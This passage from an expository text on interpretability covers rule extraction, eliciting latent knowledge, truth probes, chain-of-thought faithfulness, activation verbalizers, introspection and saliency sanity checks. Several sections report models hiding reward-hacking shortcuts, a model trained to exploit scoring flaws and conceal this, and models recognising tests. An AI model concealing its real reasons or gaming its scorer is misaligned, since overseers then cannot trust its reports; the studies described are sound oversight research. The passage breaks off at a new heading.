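Testing a rule on a sample only shows how often the network follows it, but Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove that the network always does. The method starts from the assumption that the rule is false and tracks the possible range of each unit's activation to check for a contradiction.

For example, in the five-input network from earlier, we can prove the rule "if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the output is 1" by supposing that the conditions hold but the output is 0. The total would then have to be 0 or less, but it lies between 1 and 5 whatever the values of $x_3$ and $x_4$. The rule is therefore true.

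In a network with hidden layers, the method calculates a range for each hidden unit and uses those ranges to limit the ranges in the next layer. It also works backwards, since assuming a low output can narrow the possible activations of the units that feed into it. The ranges can only shrink, and if one becomes empty, no input can break the rule.

This method never accepts a false rule, but it can miss true ones because it handles each layer separately. Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. But the ranges don't record that the two units match, so the method can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 1. It couldn't even prove that the output stays below 0.5.

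Thrun tried the method on a network that had learned how a robot arm's joint angles determine the position of its tip. He wanted rules for telling whether the arm would hit the table. Starting from a single arm position, his program widened the allowed range of each joint angle as long as it could prove the rule. One rule lost eight of its ten original limits and covered 17.1% of all possible arm positions.

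Most rules covered much less. The first 10 covered 30.2% of the positions on average, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. The later rules filled small gaps near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. That boundary is curved, so no finite number of box-shaped rules could cover everything. Thrun's program could find and prove rules, but a complete description was too long to produce, even though the network had only five hidden units.

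Checking extracted rules can also become intractable. Wurm's results show that checking an if-then or M-of-N rule is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, which explains why a method like Thrun's can't be both fast and complete for every network. A single counterexample disproves a false rule and is quick to check, but nobody knows a kind of proof that would always be short for a true rule. Wurm wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Thrun had done so three decades earlier.

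Wurm converts a logic puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving the simple rule "the output is always below 1" then requires proving that the puzzle has no solution. He also showed that it can be intractable to tell whether any ReLU network could obey all the rules in a set.

### What worst-case results leave open

A worst-case result shows that some networks are hard for any method, but the networks people train could be much easier, since training doesn't normally produce networks that encode hard logic puzzles. Barceló and colleagues call for a finer analysis of what makes particular models hard to interpret, and Audemard and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out how hard their nine questions are in practice.

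Rule searches that seem infeasible in theory can be fast in practice. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) reports an exhaustive search for rules that finished within 30 seconds on 59 of 62 datasets and within 3,000 seconds on the other three. This is only indirect evidence, because the program searched for rules in data rather than in networks. It also found an average of about 2,100 rules per dataset, so a reader would still have many rules to go through after a fast search.

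The hardness results for checking apply to exact answers, and estimates take much less computation. The earlier sampling calculation showed that a few hundred queries can support a claim of 95% fidelity on cases of a given kind. That is enough for a useful summary, but not for establishing that a model will never do something. A method that counts as fast in complexity theory can also be impractical, since one whose running time grows cubically could be useless on a model with billions of weights.

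### Why rule extraction lost ground

Craven and Shavlik (1999) concluded in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* that, after nearly a decade of active research, the field had made less impact than it should have. They thought readable descriptions were needed more than ever, and blamed the lack of impact partly on issues that researchers had overlooked.

Johansson, König and Niklasson (2004) wrote in *The Truth is in There* that most researchers had tested fidelity, accuracy and comprehensibility, but had often neglected scalability and generality. Scalability meant how both a method's running time and the readability of its output changed as networks and datasets grew. Craven and Shavlik thought a method that stayed fast while its output became unreadable would be of little use. Generality meant that a method worked on networks people had already trained, without requiring a special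 design or training procedure. Ideally, it would also work on models other than neural networks.

They recommended methods that let users trade fidelity for readability, and "anytime" methods that users could stop at any point and get the best description found so far. Johansson and colleagues took up the first idea with G-REX, which evolves rules by repeatedly altering and selecting them. It scores rules higher for agreeing with the network and lower for being long.

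One study extracted rules from neural networks to predict whether car advertising would have an unusually strong effect four weeks later. Across four car brands, the rules were right 85% of the time on one measure of public awareness and 84% on another. The networks scored 82% and 84%, and ordinary decision trees 62% and 70%. One rule had only two conditions: high recent television spending and a very high previous effect. There were only 50 test weeks for each brand, so the small differences between the rules and the networks mean little. But the short rules clearly kept the networks' advantage over the trees, which suggests that some networks can be described briefly.

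Later work points to other reasons for the field's limited impact. Many methods that read individual units assumed that each unit was nearly on or nearly off, and *NN2Rules* notes that this assumption stopped fitting when ReLU units became standard in the 2010s. Researchers also had trouble showing that their rules helped anyone. They could easily count the rules, but the size of a rule set is a poor measure of how well people understand it. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (2021) found that little effort had gone into objectively judging how well such rules explained a model.

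### Explaining one answer, or training a readable model

Much of the effort moved to local explanations, which account for one answer instead of a whole model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple weighted sum to a model's answers on altered versions of a single case. A local explanation can be much shorter because it can leave out everything that matters only in other cases.

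A local explanation also leaves the reader to generalise. For the "10 of 20" network, a local explanation of a case with exactly 10 true inputs would list those 10, and another case would produce a different list. Each explanation would be short and correct, but none would mention counting, which is the one idea a reader needs. This may not matter to a rejected loan applicant, but it does matter to a scientist looking for a general law.

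Other researchers tried to avoid extraction by making models readable from the start. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use such models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. A compromise is to train a network so that rules are easier to extract. El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe doing this with training penalties that leave fewer dependencies between the network's parts.

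These are good options when a readable model performs about as well as an unreadable one. They are less useful for learning from a superhuman model, because nobody yet has a readable model that can do the same things. A simpler replacement might also lack the knowledge people hoped to extract.

### Do frontier models have short descriptions?

The pessimistic prediction is that much of the knowledge in the strongest models has no short form. A 277-number network needed thousands of rules under one exact method, and frontier models are far larger. The neuron counts reported by inneratom-ai also support this prediction. If 286,000 neurons matter for a single token, reading their labels at five seconds each would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

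Some long descriptions are useful even in part. A dictionary has no short summary, but each entry is useful without the rest. Thrun's rule covering 17.1% of arm positions was likewise correct and usable by itself. Parity is the opposite extreme, since someone who knows 19 of the 20 inputs can still only guess the answer. A model's knowledge could be too long to extract in full and still yield many separate discoveries if, like a dictionary, it has parts that are useful on their own.

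The optimistic prediction is that models seem to need long descriptions because people lack the right concepts. The modular addition network supports this, because the formula with five cosine terms is far shorter than a table of the network's 113 × 113 = 12,769 answers. To describe a new scientific idea this briefly, though, someone would first have to invent the concept.

A new concept shortens a description only where a model uses the same structure repeatedly, because readers also have to learn the concept's definition, which adds to the length. Suppose a concept takes 12 conditions to define. If it replaces those 12 conditions in 100 rules, the total falls from 1,200 conditions to 112. If it replaces them in only one rule, the total rises from 12 to 13.

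AI labour could greatly reduce the human effort needed to search for such concepts. Language models already label neurons and propose chess motifs. But to shorten the description of a model, they would have to find broader concepts that each replace many labels. The worst-case results would still apply, although language models might find shortcuts that work for a particular model.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) offers some support for both predictions. In it, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input, which requires no understanding of the model but a great deal of computation. They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of how the model worked, and that a more faithful understanding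 gave stronger guarantees. So understanding can shorten a description, and this can be measured without asking anyone how readable the description is.

The obstacle was the unexplained part of each model. Small errors with no apparent structure added up through the calculation and weakened the guarantees. A shorter proof that assumes the worst possible value for each error can guarantee very little, even if the errors mostly cancel out in practice. These were tiny models doing a task that people fully understood, so the problem is likely to be much worse in a frontier model.

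On present evidence, the pessimistic prediction looks right for complete descriptions of frontier models, while the optimistic one is plausible for narrow questions about them. Researchers could use an anytime method to help tell which applies to a particular question, by plotting fidelity on the disagreement set as the description grows. If fidelity rises quickly, a short description captures most of what is new. If it rises slowly, either no short form exists or the description is in the wrong language, and the plot can't show which. For the "10 of 20" network, for example, each plain rule covers only about 0.1% of all cases, so fidelity would rise very slowly until someone thought to count how many of the 20 conditions hold.

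## Asking a model to say what it knows

The networks that Craven, Towell and Shavlik studied could output only labels or numbers, so the description had to come from outside the network. Researchers can ask a language model why it gave an answer or what it knows about a subject. This takes much less work than the methods described so far, and the model replies in ordinary words. But a fluent explanation may have little to do with how the model got its answer.

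### Confabulation

Psychologists found the same problem in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

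In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The researchers had chosen some pairs to bring a particular word to mind later, such as "ocean" and "moon" for the detergent Tide. On average, the cues doubled how often students gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they talked about the Tide box or said their mother used Tide.

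These explanations are confabulations, meaning plausible explanations that someone produces without access to the real cause. Confabulating doesn't require any intent to deceive.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions by judging which causes seem plausible, using ideas they share with everyone else. Their best evidence is that outsiders gave much the same answers. In one experiment, students read an extract from a novel, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported, yet 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect as the readers reported.

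Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, which limits what their experiments show. They also conceded that the causes people named may often have been real, and may have mattered more than the ones the researchers had varied. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because people cited it constantly but no experimental programme was continuing its work.

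Language models learn from human writing, so they can draw on the same plausible explanations as a shopper, but the comparison is imperfect. Researchers can rerun a model on the same question with one detail changed, which they can't do with a shopper. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering also uses that text as input, so the text can be part of what causes the answer. Training can also make a model withhold what it knows, which isn't confabulation but may look the same to a reader.

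Nisbett and Wilson also expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. If the same is true of models, their explanations will be least reliable where they have found something new, because the real reason for an answer may be one no expert would think of.

### The reporter problem

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, turned this worry into a precise problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. The system then chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people.

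Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The forecast would look fine, but to make it correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply training answers only for scenarios they understand. Two very different reporters would fit those answers equally well:

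- The direct translator converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video.

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so training data with only correct answers doesn't favour either. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, which is the wrong one to learn. If people mislabel 1% of the training scenarios, the human simulator can still match every label, while the direct translator matches only 99%.

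The human simulator closely resembles the chess surrogate that always plays the masters' move, because both reproduce only what people already think. Anyone can expose the chess surrogate by comparing its moves with the engine's on the disagreement set. The same test doesn't work on the human simulator, because the predictor outputs only a video and nobody has its answer about the diamond for the cases where people would be fooled.

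One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator could use that state as a source of randomness to choose among the possibilities a person would consider consistent with the video, so its answers would vary with the state without reporting any of the predictor's knowledge.

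*Two challenges for ELK* raises a different difficulty, that a model's beliefs are hard to distinguish from its other representations. For example, a model that predicts what flat-earthers will write has to represent their claims too.

This worst-case argument shows only that the training data allow a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Translating might be easier than simulating a human, since the predictor has already computed what happened. But I would be wrong to assume this for language models, because they first learn to predict what a person would say.

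### Truth probes

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid human answers altogether. They used a probe, a simple formula that reads a property from a model's activations. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one statement giving the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and another giving the answer "no" ($x^-$). Exactly one of the two is true, so they trained the probe to minimise

$$[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

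where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to a statement. The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling for 0.5 on both. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Other properties besides truth fit this description. A probe that gives 1 to whichever statement a character called Alice would agree with, and 0 to the other, scores a perfect zero whether or not Alice is right. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved the general point in 2023. They also showed that when they added a character's opinion to the text, the probe could learn to detect that opinion instead of the right answer. A probe that detects what a typical person would believe passes the same test, so consistency alone can't distinguish a direct translator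 from a human simulator.

### Whether stated reasoning names the real cause

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is a faithful explanation if it names what produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to explain their answers. In one experiment, they showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and gave reasons that didn't mention the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares such results with those of Nisbett and Wilson.

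In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, by asking each question with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint made the model switch to that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a shortcut to a high score. The models learned to take the shortcut almost every time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

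Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely. Another test is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that such results depend on the task and the form of the reasoning as well as the model, so a single faithfulness rate for a model doesn't mean much.

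A newer model also gave answers without naming their cause. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Since the formula was the only change, it must have caused the switch. The model omitted the cause rather than giving a false explanation, and the researchers say the behaviour is sensitive to the exact prompt.

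### Turning activations into text

If a model leaves the cause out of its answer, the cause might still be in its activations. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and writes about them. Some verbalizers are ordinary models with an activation inserted into the prompt. Others, called activation oracles, learn to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples.

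Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether these methods provide information that can't be obtained from the input text alone. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer reading Llama 3.1 8B's activations got 64% right on average, and so did the same model given only the text. For Ministral, the score was 68% with the text alone and 61% with the verbalizer.

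The researchers then trained a target model on biographies of invented people. When the details fitted stereotypes about the people's names, the verbalizer named the right home country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the names, its accuracy fell to 3%. When they also made up the details themselves, it scored 0% on all six kinds of question.

In a reverse test, Li and colleagues taught invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, so the target's activations could not contain them. The verbalizer still answered correctly 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts too. It seems to have answered from its own memory. The models were small, and a simple probe also scored only about 25%, so the facts may have been hard for any method to read from the activations.

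Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need questions with known answers. They pair a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a short text, with a reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The two train together to maximise

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

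where $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the input text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this score rewards texts that identify an activation, whether or not they describe it correctly, much as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method whose texts could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

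Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that during training the autoencoder's texts became better at naming a plausible technique behind a model's answer to a mathematics problem, then got worse, even as the reconstruction score kept rising.

The texts also contain confabulations, such as a false claim that a passage about Korean history mentioned a particular historical source. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the input text. Claims about the model's reasoning might have a different error rate.

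Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. In the odd-number experiment, the researchers edited the text to say that even numbers brought a penalty, rebuilt the activation from it, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's calculations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link, but point out that the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency to produce certain outputs, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

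The same ambiguity affects a result with practical consequences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the texts suggested Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. This could happen because Claude suspected a test less often, or only because it registered that the prompts looked less artificial.

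### Planted secrets

Researchers can score a recovered answer only if they know what the model was hiding. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while refusing to state it. One gave hints about a secret word, another tailored its advice to the user's gender, and the third followed an encoded instruction. A smaller auditor model tried to guess the secret.

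Information from the activations helped the auditor in most settings. Activations from the original models, which hadn't yet learned the secrets, gave little or no help, so the auditor wasn't just benefiting from extra hints about the topic. However, the most effective techniques used only the model's input and output text, and succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the three kinds. One reason is that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the activations may not contain it.

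An earlier version of the experiment made the activation methods look better than they were, because the training data was so narrow that the models' activations were always shifted towards the secret. Adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data fixed this.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control experiment in which three copies of a model, each with a different secret word, received identical text. The same verbalizer produced a different answer for each copy. If it had merely reconstructed the text, it would have given the same answer each time.

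Anthropic ran a harder audit, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The training data included invented research describing those flaws. An auditing agent with a natural language autoencoder identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents with other tools identified it in less than 3%.

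That is a real improvement, but the audit still failed at least 85% of the time. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already held traces of the invented research, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. Whether an answer came from the activation or the copy's memory matters little to an auditor who wants to know what a model contains, but it matters a lot to anyone claiming that this knowledge produced a particular answer.

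Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that nobody had planted in the model. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. So it held information that it couldn't use when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone. Knowledge latent in a weak model may be easy for a stronger one to work out, but there is no stronger model to check the strongest ones against.

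### Introspection

A model might also be able to report on its own activations without a separate verbalizer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activations and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Models sometimes named the concept, but not consistently, and some of their other self-reports were confabulations.

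Later work qualified this result but also gave it firmer support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises evidence that models detect an injection far more reliably than they identify it. Injections can also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which inflates detection scores. But *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking the question, so the visible conversation was identical with and without it. The model's answers still carried some information about which concept had been injected, and that information could only have come from its internal state.

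Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a report to be accurate, depend on the internal state, not rely on the model's earlier output, and come from a representation of the state itself. It argues that its evidence supports calling this introspection. *Latent Introspection* leaves open a simpler explanation, in which the injected pattern persists and the model just reads it when answering.

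Training can improve self-reports. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about the model's behaviour, checking many of the answers against what the model actually did. The researchers then tested it on unfamiliar problems, such as detecting when the model had changed its answer to please a user. They measured how well each method ranked cases with the behaviour above cases without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

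| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| Outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.776 |
| Larger outside models with the observer's training | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row may overstate how much the observer benefits from access to its own internal state. The outside models with this training did worse than a different outside model without it, so the training may have suited them badly. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is a safer measure of the benefit, but it nearly disappeared when both methods reasoned before answering.

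Activations may also be of little help in predicting what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour, which is close to identifying what caused an answer.

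When training the observer, researchers can check a prediction about a model's behaviour by running the model, even if nobody understands the subject. This would be valuable with a superhuman model. But a model could predict its own chess moves perfectly without being able to explain why they are good.

### From planted facts to unknown ones

Planted-knowledge tests can show that a method recovers something the input text doesn't reveal. A method that fails them on simple facts is unlikely to recover anything subtler. Passing them is weaker evidence that a method can recover knowledge no person has, partly because the auditor gets so much help. Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, and the secret was usually a single word or one of two options. They also suggest that knowledge a model acquires through ordinary training may be spread more widely through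 the network, which would make it harder to recover.

Planted facts also already have names. A verbalizer that detects the word "gold" only has to choose a word it knows, but it would have to describe a new scientific concept by combining such words. The closest existing test is the one with made-up people and details, on which Li and colleagues' verbalizers scored 0%. Newer methods might do better, but their success with secret words doesn't show that they would.

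A harder test would use a regularity that has no name. Researchers could invent a physical law, train a model on data that follow it, and ask the model to describe what it had learned. They could then give the description to people who had never seen the data and check whether it helped them predict the model's answers in new cases. Even this would be easier than describing a real discovery, because a person must be able to state a law to invent it.

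## Ruling out structure that the method itself produced

Li and colleagues' verbalizers described facts that weren't in the activations they were reading. Methods that produce diagrams or numbers can fail in a similar way by returning a tidy structure that comes mostly from the method's settings. Researchers were already arguing about this in the early 1990s, when they began extracting rules from recurrent networks.

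### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and, after each one, updates its state, a list of activations that holds everything it retains about the sequence so far. Researchers trained small recurrent networks to accept some strings of symbols and reject others, then tried to work out what rule the networks had learned.

They typically wrote the rule as a finite-state machine, according to the review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. This machine has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. For example, the rule "accept strings with an even number of 1s" needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

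The extraction had three main steps:

1. Run the network on many strings and record its state after every symbol.
2. Divide the recorded states into groups, either with a clustering program that puts nearby states together or by cutting each unit's range into equal intervals.
3. Treat each group as one state of the machine, and record which group the network moves to after each symbol.

A standard procedure then merged machine states that behaved identically. If a network had learned the even-number rule, its recorded states might fall into two clear clumps, and the method would recover the two-state machine.

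### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen objected that this procedure could return a finite-state machine even when the network didn't work like one. In such a machine, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering groups situations whose activations are close together, but that doesn't guarantee they will lead to the same outputs.

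One of his examples uses no network. It starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops any whole-number part. At each step, the number is labelled A if it is below 1/3, C if it is above 2/3, and B otherwise. Nothing here is random, but someone who saw only the letters would find A followed by A or B, B followed by C or A, and C followed by B or C. A machine extracted from these groups would seem to move to its next state by chance.

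Using smaller groups doesn't help. Doubling stretches the widest group to twice its width, so no single group can hold all the results. Two numbers that start 0.001 apart are about half the line apart after nine steps, and halving the starting gap delays this by only one step.

Kolen showed the same behaviour in a recurrent network with three units. He started it from 1,000 states, all within 0.01 of one point. By the seventh step their outputs were no longer all the same, and by the fiftieth the states had spread across the full range the network visits. He added that it is very difficult to tell a small machine with random transitions from a large deterministic one.

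He also argued that the choice of groups can determine how complex a system appears. Computer scientists rank languages by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. A finite-state machine is enough for a regular language. A context-free language, such as brackets nested to any depth, needs a memory that can grow, and a context-sensitive language needs an even more flexible one.

An observer could check a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals, writing "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The slower the wheel, the longer the runs, with no upper limit. The strings from wheels of every speed form a context-free language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because recognising it requires remembering how many r's there were, however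 long the run.

Now the observer divides the view into three regions instead of two and writes "c" for the one in the centre. Each turn gives a run of r's, a run of c's and a run of l's, again of nearly equal length. A context-free grammar can't match the lengths of three runs, so the language is context-sensitive, even though the wheels have not changed.

The example is slightly less damaging than it looks. With two regions, a wheel turning at one fixed speed produces at most three different sentences, which a finite-state machine can handle easily. The extra complexity comes partly from pooling wheels of every speed, whereas someone who extracts rules from a trained network studies a single system. But Kolen's main point, that a description's complexity can come from the observer's choices, still holds.

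### Replies to Kolen

Kolen conceded that none of this may matter to an engineer who trains a network only to get a finite-state machine and then throws the network away. Zhou later called this practice "rule extraction using neural networks". Kolen's exception doesn't cover anyone who claims that the machine shows what the network learned.

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, turned the objection into a test. If a network really works like a finite-state machine, the machine extracted from it should eventually stop gaining states as the analysis gets finer. Otherwise, it should keep growing.

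The networks had two recurrent units, so every state was a point in a square. The extraction method divided the square into accepted and rejected points, then kept splitting any region whose points led to different regions. The method was run on a grid of 200 × 200 points and again on a grid of 500 × 500. The networks had learned seven small sets of example strings, and for each set a machine with at most five states was known to fit.

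| Network | States found, 200 × 200 | States found, 500 × 500 | States in smallest known machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

Five of the seven networks had apparently learned something that no finite-state machine could match exactly, even though they classified all their training strings correctly. With more training, the machines extracted from networks 4 and 6 settled at four and three states respectively, at both resolutions. A single round of training shrank network 4's machine from 2,564 states to 4, while moving the weights by a total distance of only 0.004. The other three networks still hadn't settled after 10,000 rounds.

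So Kolen was right about only some networks. Blair and Pollack also cite a proof by Casey that if a network robustly behaves as a finite-state machine, a fine enough division will recover that machine. Their own test isn't a proof, because a machine could stay the same size between two resolutions and grow at a third. The test also becomes impractical in larger networks. With 50 units, cutting each unit's range into just two intervals gives about a million billion cells.

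Later methods grouped states by their behavior instead of their position. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, describes a program that splits a group when its members lead to different outputs or different next groups, and merges groups when nothing in the recorded data suggests that their future outputs could differ. This is close to the definition of a state that Kolen wanted, and it worked on a network with 1,000 recurrent units. But the program checks only the recorded data, which came from 200 sentences of one form, and not every possible future input.

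Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's outputs to correct the finite-state machine they extracted from it. They used L*, an algorithm that learns such a machine from answers to two kinds of question, whether a given string is acceptable and whether a proposed machine is right. Running the network on the string answers the first kind. For the second, the program compares the proposed machine with a rough clustering of the network's states. When the two disagree about a string, the program runs the network on it to see which is wrong, and then either L* revises the machine or the program splits a cluster.

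The program therefore uses the clustering only to decide where to look, and every state in the final machine is there because an actual string showed it was needed. For each of the seven languages that Blair and Pollack used, the program recovered the correct machine in under two seconds, from networks with much larger states.

The program also found mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the program found that the network accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @ sign. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no such errors.

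However, the program couldn't produce a good description of the email network. Its last complete attempt had 134 states and was barely better than guessing on the training strings. On another network, trained to recognise balanced brackets, every machine it extracted handled nesting only up to a fixed depth, which each correction raised by one. Any finite-state machine has such a limit, so the limit in each description doesn't show whether the network had one too. Weiss and colleagues had removed the arbitrary clusters, but they still had to choose the form of the description in advance.

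### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. Analyzing a scan involves a very large number of separate tests, and about 5 in every 100 tests on pure noise will pass the usual 5% threshold. The researchers used the salmon to show what happens when nobody corrects for this.

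*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the name for a similar problem in AI research, where a method finds a plausible explanation in a network that can't contain one. The simplest test is to give the network random weights and rerun the whole analysis.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer, depend on the network's trained weights. They replaced those weights with random ones, layer by layer. Maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a network. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change.

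In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so a network could only memorise them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had explained the answer. Maps from some other methods still showed the outline of a bird after randomisation, but their marking of which parts counted for or against the answer had become meaningless. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed this.

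In reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images. The researchers made pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for one with random weights, so it passed the check. When a picture contains just one object, a good map and a useless map may both highlight it, so a method can fail this control because the test cases are too easy.

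### Features and probes in random language models

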